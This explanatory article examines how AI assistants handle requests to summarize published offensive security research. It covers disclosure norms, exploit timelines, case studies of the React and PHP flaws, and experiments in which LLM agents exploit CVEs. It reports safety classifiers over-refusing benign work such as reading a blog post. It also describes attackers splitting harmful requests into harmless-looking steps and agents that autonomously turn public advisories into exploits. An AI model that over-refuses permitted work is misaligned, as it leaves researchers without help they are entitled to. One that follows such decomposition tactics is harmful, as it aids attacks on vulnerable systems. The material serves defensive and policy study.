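# How AI assistants should handle requests to summarize and explain published offensive security research

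## What is published offensive security research, and what are assistants asked to do with it?

Offensive security research finds or demonstrates ways to attack computer systems, usually so that someone can fix them. Security companies, universities, government teams and hobbyists do this research and publish much of what they find. They usually study vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that let someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Publications range from two-line warnings to complete working attacks. People increasingly read them with the help of AI assistants, which are chat programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that run on large language models. Users paste in a report or give its name, then ask for a summary, a translation or an explanation.

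Most of this material, like security tools, is dual use, meaning it is useful for both defence and attack. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay on refusal policy by Irregular, a security company that works with AI developers, gives the examples of Wireshark, which records network traffic, and Metasploit, which runs exploits. Defenders and attackers regularly use both. A paragraph explaining a flaw can likewise help an administrator decide which server to update or an intruder decide which one to attack.

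### The kinds of document

A vulnerability often becomes public through a vendor advisory, a notice in which a product's maker tells customers that a flaw exists, which versions have it and which update removes it. A CVE record usually appears at about the same time. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international catalogue that gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, also called a CVE. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a record must include at least one affected product, the type or cause of the flaw, a prose description, and a link to at least one public source. The rules recommend naming the fixed versions but do not call for an explanation of how to carry out the attack. A record also cannot be the only place where a flaw is first disclosed, so every record links to at least one other document, which may be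 far more detailed.

According to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*, a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, administrators and security staff use CVE records to make sure they are discussing the same flaw and to decide what to repair first.

The technical write-up is the researcher's own account of where the flaw is, how they found it, why the system behaves as it does and what an attacker could gain. Write-ups vary greatly in detail. *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, published by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between researchers and vendors, describes some disclosures that only warn of a general problem in a product and others that include actual examples of how to attack it. Such an example is called a proof of concept, a minimal exploit written to show that a vulnerability is real. How much researchers publish,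 and when, depends partly on coordinated disclosure, the custom of telling a product's maker about a flaw first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline.

A proof of concept can need much more work before it becomes a dependable attack. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used method for rating how serious a flaw is, has a field for how far exploitation has progressed, and CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* reproduces its definitions. In the current version, a flaw is "unreported" when nobody knows of public exploit code or attacks, "proof-of-concept" when code is public but nobody has reported an attack, and "attacked" when someone has reported one or has built a toolkit that makes attacks easier. Earlier versions had a finer scale that separated proof-of-concept code, which might need substantial modification by a skilled attacker, from functional code, which works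 in most situations where the flaw exists. A person might ask an assistant to make those modifications. This matters because easy-to-use exploit code or instructions add unskilled people to the pool of possible attackers, according to the CVSS 4.0 specification, which Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0* quotes in the documentation of a software library.

Other documents are based on attacks that have already happened. A malware analysis describes what a hostile program does, how it hides and what traces it leaves on a machine. A threat-intelligence report describes a group of attackers, including whom they target, what tools they favour and how a victim could recognise them. Security teams read it to judge whether their organisation is likely to be attacked.

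In an academic attack paper, researchers try to show that a whole class of systems is weak, often by measuring many products, and they commonly propose a defence. Researchers who study jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model so that its safeguards fail, similarly test which methods work, on which models and how often. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, notes in a 2026 proposal for rating jailbreaks that some allow only minor misbehaviour while others allow a wide range of harmful outputs. The company also invites security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks they find in its Fable 5 model.

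The readers, like the documents, are varied. Software maintainers want to know whether their own code has the same mistake. Analysts turn write-ups into rules that detect an attack. Students learn the subject from old cases, journalists need an accurate account in plain words, and policy staff need to know how bad a problem is without reading any code. Attackers also read this research, sometimes soon after it is published. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, advises defenders to assume that a serious CVE can become a working exploit within hours of disclosure, rather than the weeks they might once have counted on.

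### The ladder of requests

In this invented example, companies run a file-sharing server called Brackenfile for their staff. Visitors are supposed to log in, but one older page doesn't require it, so a stranger can read other people's files. The flaw is numbered CVE-1900-20417 (the CVE Program reserves numbers beginning with CVE-1900 for examples and tests). The maker has fixed it in version 6.3, and a researcher has published a write-up in Portuguese with a short proof of concept. A person might ask an assistant for several kinds of help with this research, each going a step further than the last.

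| Rung | What the person wants | Invented request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Say what it is | "What is CVE-1900-20417?" |
| 2 | Say who is affected | "We run Brackenfile 6.1. Is that one of the bad versions?" |
| 3 | Translate or summarize a write-up | "Put this Portuguese post into English and cut it to a page for my manager." |
| 4 | Explain the cause | "Why didn't the login protect the older page?" |
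| 5 | Derive detection and repair | "What would this look like in our logs, and how should the developers correct it?" |
| 6 | Reproduce the attack | "Build a working version that I can run on my test server." |
| 7 | Adapt it to another target | "Change it so that it works on a rival product with a similar page." |
| 8 | Use it on a live system | "Run it against this company's server and fetch the files." |

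Only the first four rungs are summary and explanation. The third is the clearest case of a transformation task, in which the user supplies text and asks the assistant to summarize, translate, explain or reformat it. The user already has the substance of the answer, and the assistant changes its form. Explaining the cause is also a transformation task if the write-up contains the explanation. If it doesn't, the assistant has to work out the cause, and the answer includes information that the document lacked.

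Detection and repair also go beyond the text, but they mostly help the defender. An intruder could still use a list of the traces that defenders look for to avoid leaving them. On the sixth rung, the assistant begins to produce an attack. Many honest people ask for this, such as an administrator who wants to confirm that the update worked. The eighth rung requires the assistant to be an agent, a system with tools that let it act on other computers.

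In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between describing an attack and performing it. Most of the team work at Irregular. One of their test requests asks an agent to collect files that probably hold passwords from a company's cloud storage and then delete the activity logs. The experts who labelled it judged that complying would contribute meaningfully to an attack, because the model would carry out the core steps rather than just describe or analyse them. People disagree about how to score the levels between description and performance, and about where refusal should begin.

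The ladder sorts requests by what the assistant does, not by uplift, which is how much further a person gets with the assistant than with the tools and information they already had. A summary of a clear English blog post gives a competent English reader almost no uplift. A translation of the Portuguese post gives more to someone who can't read Portuguese, though both requests are on the third rung. Uplift also depends on the person, since an expert might rewrite the Brackenfile proof of concept for another product in an afternoon, while a beginner might never manage it alone.

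A conversation can also move up the rungs one question at a time. An administrator might ask what the flaw is, learn that version 6.1 has it, read the summary, ask why it happened, install the update and then want to test it. Each question follows naturally from the last, and after a few minutes the conversation has reached the sixth rung without anyone intending harm. Linder and colleagues show how small the steps can be with a single request that grows clause by clause. The first form asks a model to check some private code for syntax errors. The second asks for common security flaws instead, the third adds an exploit for any flaw found, and the fourth adds finding targets on the internet and attacking them. The team rate the first form as contributing almost nothing to an attack and the last as fully or almost fully automating one.

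Some users climb the rungs on purpose, or hide that they are climbing. Irregular points out that a person can break a harmful request into several steps that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an attack operation that Anthropic described in 2025, as a real case in which many requests that were each of little value added up to a serious capability. They conclude that a company must judge each request separately but also needs controls that assess requests together. When a user asks for a summary or explanation, a third-rung question may be one piece of an attack, but it may equally be all that a student wanted to know.

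### Four places where a company decides the answer

The first is the company's written policy. According to Linder and colleagues, developers typically start with a detailed document, such as a model specification or a constitution, that describes how the model should behave. The developers then use the document to produce training examples, some written by people and some by machines. If the policy is vague about the boundary between the fourth and sixth rungs, the model will therefore probably draw that boundary inconsistently.

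Irregular lists five policy options: allow, allow and monitor, allow after some verification of the user, refuse and monitor, and refuse. Another is the safe completion, an answer that gives the harmless part of what the user asked for and leaves out the harmful part. For example, an assistant could answer the seventh-rung request about Brackenfile's rival by explaining how the rival's developers might check for the same mistake, without supplying attack code.

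The second place is the model's training. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that developers train models to decline certain requests because current models can produce harmful content, that content resembles legitimate content, and a model will ordinarily try to do what the user wants. This training works unevenly, partly because users can phrase a request in endless ways and partly because a model may respond differently to the same words on different occasions. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions and differed only in its introductory text.

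Training can improve a model's resistance to people who try to get past its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests did not measure the opposite error, over-refusal, which is declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one.

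The third place is the safety classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and can block them. The user then does not get the main model's answer, even if that model would have helped. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a different model, Opus 4.8, respond to the cybersecurity and biology queries that Fable would not handle, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported.

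Security researchers complained within days. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news item that relays reporting by TechCrunch, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team, who said that Fable refused even a task as innocent as reading a blog post. That is a third-rung request at most. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, guessed that the screening reacted to keywords. In the system card for a later version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers would still block "some benign or borderline uses", though with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. It says it chose a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable. A refusal to summarize a write-up may therefore result from a margin set with the upper rungs in mind, even if no one at the company considers the summary dangerous.

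The last place is the account, where a company can offer verified access, a programme that relaxes safeguards for users whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic's version, the Cyber Verification Program, lets vetted professionals use its models for legitimate offensive work without the cyber safeguards, according to The Hacker News. Irregular mentions checks ranging from a phone number to the full identity checks used in banking.

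OpenAI also applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher-risk, so the model refuses a broader range of their requests. It planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme named Daybreak Blue. Two people who type the same sixth-rung request about Brackenfile may therefore get different answers from the same model. OpenAI was cautious because Astra is its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each step.

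All four places exist only when the company runs the model itself. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the maker's supervision. The maker can still write a policy and train the model to follow it, but the person who runs the copy can leave out the classifiers, and there is no account to restrict. Rescorla reports that removing a model's learned refusals is relatively easy and causes little loss of ability, that altered versions of popular models are already widely available, and that a maker cannot take back a model once it is public. A determined and well-funded attacker whom a hosted assistant turns away can use an open-weight model instead, but must supply the computers and, Rescorla estimates, accept results slightly behind those of the best hosted models.

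## Why are attacks published, and does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Researchers publish attacks to warn the people at risk and to push vendors to fix their products. Publishing also helps researchers build careers and security companies win customers. Researchers have disagreed for decades about how much to reveal and when. As a result, the write-ups that people now paste into AI assistants differ in how much they reveal, usually depending on what each author thought it right to withhold.

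### The argument over disclosure

Supporters of full disclosure want all the details made public quickly, including those an attacker could use. In the early 1990s researchers often reported flaws privately to vendors who did nothing, and in 1993 some of them began posting their findings to a mailing list called Bugtraq. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the practice "a damned good idea" in a 2007 essay. In Schneier's view, a vendor treats a secret flaw as a public-relations problem because customers suffer most of the harm from an attack, and only publicity makes delay worse for the vendor than fixing the flaw. Secrecy also works only if attackers don't find the flaw themselves. Meanwhile, customers who don't know about it can't protect themselves, for instance by turning a feature off.

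Others would warn people about a flaw without publishing how to exploit it. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made this case in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), after a series of worms (programs that spread on their own between computers) had damaged networks around the world. Culp complained that researchers had already published instructions or sample code for exploiting the flaws the worms used. Culp argued that an administrator doesn't need to know how an attack works to install the fix, so the instructions mostly help attackers.

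Eric Rescorla raised a more basic doubt in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). Publishing a flaw reveals it to attackers who didn't know about it, and they can then target anyone who is slow to install the fix. Rescorla thought this harm was justified only if attackers would probably have found the same flaw anyway, or if each discovery noticeably reduced the number of flaws left to find. The vulnerability records of the time showed little evidence that the number of remaining flaws was falling.

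Most of the field has settled on coordinated disclosure as a compromise. Its supporters accept that a vendor needs time to prepare a fix, but they want a deadline so that the vendor can't bury the problem. Anthropic gives the usual justification, which is that security professionals have long believed published reports help the people who fix flaws more than those who exploit them. The company also quotes the US government's view that responsible disclosure serves the national interest "in the vast majority of cases". It offers no measurements, and it concedes that attackers can sometimes build exploits from public reports or from the fixes themselves. The government's position also allows exceptions, and intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use.

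Much of this dispute depends on how often two parties find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of secret exploits and estimated that outsiders independently found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a year. That same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of several large software projects to estimate a yearly rate of 15% to 20%. At the lower rate, a flaw can stay secret for a long time.

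AI has probably raised the rate at which different people find the same flaw. In August 2026, two organisations reported the same underlying flaw in PHP, a programming language used on most websites, on the same day, and a third reported it within two weeks. One case can't establish a rate, and these auditors were all looking hard at the same program. But if many people have tools that can find the same flaw, keeping it secret protects users for less time.

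### How long researchers hold things back

Several organisations have set rules for coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC has had a fixed disclosure deadline since 2000, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, has a longer one. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018), the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, is written for vendors. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy is one of the field's main academic conferences, and most researchers post their code on GitHub.

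| Rule | What the author holds back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Public notice of the flaw | 45 days from the first report, whether or not a fix exists |
| Project Zero ("90+30") | Technical details and proof of concept | 90 days if the vendor has no fix; if a fix arrives within the 90 days, until 30 days after it |
| ISO/IEC 29147 | Public details, while vendor and finder coordinate | No fixed period |
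| IEEE Symposium | The published paper | 45 to 90 days after the authors tell the vendor |
| GitHub (2021) | Nothing in general, but no code that directly supports an ongoing attack | No fixed period |

CERT/CC shortens or extends its deadline when necessary, for example when attackers are already using a flaw. When it introduced the policy, it also said it would not distribute exploits, because few people benefit from them compared with the number harmed by their malicious use. This is close to Culp's position, except that CERT/CC sets a deadline.

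Project Zero adopted the extra 30 days in 2021 to give users time to install a fix before the details came out. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days to produce a fix. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces the vendor, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, but withholds the technical details. The team was worried that after the maker of a component finishes a fix, the companies that build the component into their products may take months to pass it on. With early notice, those companies know to expect a fix. Attackers also learn which product to examine, although Project Zero judged that so little information would not materially help them.

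Besides a delay, the IEEE Symposium requires authors to describe in the submitted paper what they have done, or plan to do, about the flaws they found. It accepts longer delays only in exceptional cases. USENIX Security, another leading conference, has required a discussion of ethics in every paper since 2025. It also expects authors to share their code and data unless they can justify withholding them, so researchers who submit attack papers face pressure both to share their work and to hold some of it back.

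GitHub wrote its rule after a dispute over its removal of a proof of concept for flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's mail server. Microsoft released emergency fixes on 2 March 2021, when attackers were already using the flaws. About a week later Nguyen Jang, a Vietnamese researcher, posted the proof of concept on GitHub, which removed it within hours. Several researchers accused GitHub of protecting a product of Microsoft, its owner, at the expense of research into a flaw that already had a fix. Marcus Hutchins, a malware analyst, defended the removal, saying that more than 50,000 servers still lacked the fix.

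After consulting the security community, GitHub announced in June 2021 that it explicitly allows dual-use research, including exploits and malware samples. It reserved the right to restrict content used in an active attack campaign, usually by requiring visitors to log in. GitHub therefore doesn't generally test exploit code for safety before hosting it, and an author may post code the day they write it.

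All these rules assume a product whose maker can ship a fix, which makes them an awkward fit for jailbreaks.

### What happened after publication

Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang tested the claim directly in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006). They compared attacks on flaws that were still secret, public flaws without a fix, and public flaws with one. The attacks were recorded by honeypots, decoy computers that researchers leave open to observe break-ins.

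On average, the last group attracted the most attacks, but the pattern changed once the team accounted for the passage of time. A fix for an already known flaw reduced attacks, while a fix that revealed a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks that gradually faded, probably because the fix showed attackers where the mistake was. Honeypots mostly catch indiscriminate attacks, however, so the study provides little evidence about intruders who pick one victim and work quietly.

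Publication also affects vendors. In a 2010 study with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, Arora and Telang found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. This supports Schneier's main argument, and the effect wouldn't show up in a count of attacks alone.

*Before We Knew It* (2012), by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, reports the largest increase in attacks after disclosure. They searched records of the files downloaded by 11 million computers for files that antivirus companies later recognised as exploits. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before the public knew of them, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average and usually hit few computers. After disclosure the number of attacks rose, in the most extreme case by a factor of about 100,000.

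This is strong evidence that attackers read what researchers publish, but it doesn't show that publication did more harm than silence. Attacks before disclosure hit people who had no defence, whereas many of the later ones must have failed against computers that were already patched. Bilge and Dumitras also could not observe how long the secret attacks would have continued if nobody had disclosed the flaws.

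Most flaws never get public exploit code. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (2020), Allen Householder and colleagues checked about 75,000 CVEs published between 2013 and 2019 for matching exploit code in two large public collections, Metasploit and the Exploit Database. Only about 4% had such code within a year. The true share was somewhat higher, since the study didn't count code posted elsewhere. Even so, a typical request to explain a CVE concerns a flaw with no ready-made attack in circulation.

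Kenna Security, a company that helped customers decide which flaws to fix first, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, found in 2018 that attackers were about seven times as likely to use a flaw if exploit code for it was public. Some of this association would exist even if publication didn't help attackers, since researchers and criminals both prefer to write exploits for flaws in popular products. A 2021 report in the same series, *Prioritization to Prediction*, concluded that releasing exploit code gave attackers a head start of about 47 days over defenders. Sanabria, a security analyst, reports that the research firm Root Evidence concluded that public proofs of concept are a poor sign of whether criminals have a working exploit. This is compatible with Kenna and Cyentia's 2018 finding if many public exploits don't work and many working ones stay private.

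None of these studies measures the net effect of publication on people's security. They provide stronger support for disclosing a flaw along with its fix than for publishing a working exploit before most users have had time to install the fix.

Defenders have less time to install fixes than they used to. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days after a fix's release to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, identified 884 flaws whose first known attacks came to light in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 29% of them on or before the day the CVE appeared, up from about 24% the year before. These figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so the 29% is not a share of all new CVEs.

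Cases from 2026 fit the trend. Attackers used a flaw in Magento, a program for running online shops, within hours of the security company Sansec publishing a detailed write-up in March, according to MacDonald's *Magento PolyShell* (2026). MacDonald, who writes defensive tools, still thanked Sansec because the detail had let defenders respond quickly. In July the firm Searchlight Cyber disclosed a flaw in WordPress, the most popular program for building websites, and other people put proof-of-concept tools on GitHub within hours. A researcher released the full account only after those tools were circulating, according to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026), so holding back the details gained defenders less than a day. Sometimes attackers don't need the disclosure at all. MacDonald's *Field Notes* (2026) describes 17 days of quiet probing for a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing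 web servers, before the program's maker said anything in public.

AI accounts for part of this acceleration, though nobody has separated its effect from that of better tools and more organised criminals. In April 2025 the researcher Matthew Keeley used AI models to turn the fix for a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in an afternoon, before anyone had published one. This is a single case, involving an expert and a suitable flaw. AI also helps people find flaws, which increases the number that maintainers must fix and disclose.

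### The React flaw of December 2025

React is a widely used library for building web pages, and its Server Components run partly on the website's server. CVE-2025-55182, a flaw in Server Components, let a stranger run programs on that server without logging in. It received the maximum severity score of 10.

- 29 November 2025: Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, reported the flaw to Meta, the company that created React.
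- 30 November: Meta confirmed the report and began work on a fix.
- 1 December: The React team had a fix and started working privately with hosting companies, some of which could shield their customers in advance.
- 3 December: React published the fix and announced the flaw. Amazon's threat-intelligence team reported that groups linked to the Chinese state were trying to exploit it within hours.
- 4 December: A working proof of concept appeared in public, after a day in which many supposed ones had failed. Davidson had held back the original proof of concept and released it soon afterwards.
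- 5 December: The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to use. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, suffered an outage of about 25 minutes after a change it made to protect customers from the flaw.
- 11 December: The React team disclosed two further, less serious flaws, which researchers had found while examining the fix.

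The vendor had four days between the report and publication, far less than any of the customary deadlines allow, and used them well. Attackers still began on the first day. Amazon saw many of them using public proofs of concept that could not have worked, and one group spent nearly an hour adjusting its attempts against a single target. The announcement and the fix prompted these attacks before a reliable exploit was public, so Davidson's restraint could have delayed only the people who needed finished code.

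### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs on some 70% of websites. The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a server under the right conditions. The early history comes from *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), by the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that funds much of the language's development.

- 2024: While repairing something else, a developer found the first signs of one of the flaws. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".
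- 11 August 2026: Calif, a security firm, reported a working attack with the same cause. OpenAI reported that cause independently on the same day, and Wiz, another security firm, reported further ways to attack it on 24 August.
- 25 September: Developers proposed the fix that PHP eventually released. It changed 390 files, according to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. The plan was to protect the largest web hosts before telling the public on 22 October.
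- 17 October: The first attempts at exploitation took place, four days before the release, as Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported afterwards.
- 20 October: The secret came out. An anonymous forum post, a screenshot of an exploit tool and a short video spread online, and the security company watchTowr confirmed that the flaws were real. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reported that the user had not known of any restrictions.
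- 21 October: PHP released the fixes a day early. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.
- 22 October: Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Banks in Japan had gone offline.
- 23 and 24 October: An attacker was breaking into firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network. The security company Dream, which published its findings days later, counted 24 compromised firewalls and dated most of the attacks to these two days.
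- 26 October: A Dutch research laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation requests from over 600 addresses. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers.
- 23 November: A related flaw had reopened the same line of attack, as Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported.

The leak had several sources. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif had published the video by mistake and that the Foundation believes it sped up work on exploits. Several supposed exploits circulated that evening, but the Foundation found none that worked. Early the next day Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in confidence, shipped it to its own users before the official release. The Foundation objected that attackers could now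 study the fix while everyone else waited. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, answered that reports of exploitation justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't withstand scrutiny. Amazon later found attempts from 17 October, which give Lorenc some support but don't show that any attack succeeded.

The expected wave of break-ins did not arrive in October. Dozens of experts told Greig (2026) that most of the available proofs of concept worked only in ideal laboratory conditions (*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*). Two large security firms, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, withdrew early reports that had linked successful attacks to the flaws. Even the 35 successes were against decoys that the researcher had set up to be unusually easy to attack, according to SC Media UK's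 *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Jake Knott of watchTowr remarked that the whole industry had spent a week "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell", meaning that it had paid AI models to work on the problem, but reliable, indiscriminate exploitation still wasn't happening.

At least one company, the software auditor Trail of Bits, had got further. It had an exploit that its chief executive described as "production-grade", but did not publish it.

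The attack on the firewalls gives a better idea of who could use the flaws. Dream found that the attacker had a private exploit for that model of firewall and had narrowed about 19,000 devices to 240 targets, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). The company suspects a Chinese group, partly because of the tools it found, which included Chinese AI models and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It is unclear how much the AI contributed, or whether the attacker learned of the flaw from the leak, from the fix or independently.

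*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) concludes that coordinated disclosure worked because the secret mostly held until the large hosts had protection. Whittaker also credits luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Both explanations are plausible, and one episode can't show which mattered more. By December, people in the industry were asking whether they had overreacted, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) takes up that question. The small number of known victims doesn't show that they had, since emergency fixes and taking websites offline presumably prevented some attacks.

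### What public status shows about harm

Attackers can read a public document even if an assistant declines to explain it, and the most capable of them probably did so on the day it was published. For an old and famous flaw, this nearly settles whether an assistant should explain it. Anthropic illustrates this in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that caused a worldwide emergency in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding the flaw in 2021, the jailbreak would have been rated serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same output would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

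By contrast, few people will have acted on a document that came out this morning, and many never will. Cisco's Talos research group estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable PHP systems might not receive a fix, partly because the PHP project no longer repairs versions older than 8.2. The owners of those systems are still in danger after the news is old. They also have the most use for a clear explanation, because they must replace the software or shield it in some other way.

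It also matters whether a working attack is public or only a description of the flaw. On 21 October anyone could read the official notice of the PHP flaws, but as far as Sanabria could tell in the following week, none of the public exploits worked. A user who pasted the notice into an assistant and asked for an explanation was therefore asking for public information, but a request to turn the same page into a dependable attack was for something that was not public.

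Attacks are sometimes published by accident, and what is published can be wrong. The PHP video was released by mistake, and the rumours that followed were accurate about the danger but often wrong about the remedy. The most widely repeated advice was to change one setting, but Daubois, a member of the PHP security team, says this protected against only one of the two flaws. None of the write-ups Daubois had read mentioned the temporary measure that the official notice listed first for the other flaw. An assistant that summarized those write-ups would have given an attacker very little, but it could have led an administrator to believe that a vulnerable server was safe. Daubois's advice for the next leak is to trust the severity but check the mitigation, and an assistant could check the rumoured fix against the vendor's notice.

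## How much can an assistant add to what is already public?

An assistant that repeats a public write-up gives an attacker almost nothing if the attacker is a competent reader and the document is clear. The user has often pasted in the facts already, and the original stays available if the assistant refuses. The assistant can add more when its answer includes work that the user hadn't done and couldn't easily do.

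An assistant saves little search time on a single flaw, since a search engine finds most CVE records in seconds, but it saves more when someone wants to go through thousands of them. Free tools could translate a document like the Portuguese post about Brackenfile long before chat assistants existed, so an assistant mainly adds accuracy with technical language to the translation.

Filling gaps in the public record matters more. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that public vulnerability databases often lack the vulnerable code, setup instructions, a working exploit and a way to check that the exploit worked. Authors often keep exploit code confidential for ethical reasons. An assistant that reconstructs the missing part reverses the author's decision, even if it used only public sources. Combining sources can have the same effect,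 because an advisory, a fix and an old conference paper may together reveal something that none of them contains.

An assistant can also correct mistakes. The attackers who wasted time on broken proofs of concept for the React flaw would have benefited from knowing which ones were broken and why. An administrator testing a server would have wanted the same correction.

### Uplift against the tools of the day

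Researchers usually express uplift as how often people succeed with the assistant minus how often they succeed with what they already had. The second number changes as other tools improve, so the same help from a model can add less later. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, finding the flaw counts as a serious gain in December 2021 and as none today.

Someone who asks an assistant to explain Log4Shell already knows the flaw exists, so how much the assistant adds depends on what other explanations they could read. On the first day after a flaw is disclosed, there may be only a short notice. A few weeks later there are detailed articles, videos and training courses, and one more explanation adds very little. An assistant's explanation is therefore most useful to both attackers and defenders in the first hours and days, when many systems still lack the fix.

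A measurement of uplift from 2025 is already out of date, because both the assistant and the alternatives have changed quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI calculated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had put the doubling time at eight months. At the faster rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, and newer models have since exceeded that projection.

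Anthropic measures a model's uplift against a baseline that includes other widely available models, so each capable model that one company releases lowers the measured uplift of the next company's model. If every company measured this way, each could truthfully report that its own model added almost nothing, even though all the models together had made attacks much easier.

Uplift also differs between beginners and experts, and a single score can't represent both. Anthropic's draft scale measures whether an output would speed up people who already know the field, and gives a lower score if only an expert could tell good outputs from bad ones. This makes sense for the most dangerous work, which beginners rarely attempt. But beginners are far more numerous, and a small gain for each could still add up to many more attacks on badly maintained systems.

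### Experiments with public vulnerability descriptions

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. The researchers reproduced 15 known flaws in open-source software on isolated test systems and gave them to agents built on ten models. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts when it could read the CVE description. Without the description, it exploited one (7%). The other nine models exploited none, even with the description.

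The gap between 87% and 7% shows how much a short public description could help an AI system, though it is less clear why it helped so much. Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five cases but could exploit only one of them, so the description apparently did more than help it find the flaw. The agent could also search the web, and a description may have led it to more detailed accounts by other people. When given descriptions, the agent failed on two flaws. One had a detailed description in Chinese, which the team thought might have confused an agent with English instructions. This is weak evidence that language was an obstacle for GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken.

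In 2025 Ullah and colleagues tested AI agents on hundreds of flaws, where earlier researchers had tested only a handful. Their system, CVE-GENIE, uses several agents to collect the public information about a flaw, rebuild the vulnerable software, write an exploit and check that it works. It reproduced 428 of 841 recent CVEs, about 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 each. In an earlier study they cite, human experts spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, or roughly ten hours each.

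CVE-GENIE's hardest step was usually installing the old software and getting it to run properly, because advisories don't include instructions for that. One of its agents condenses the public documents into notes for the others. The team considered this summarizing "trivial" and gave it to a small, cheap model, using stronger models for later steps. When they tried a strong model on its own, it could not complete the whole process for any CVE.

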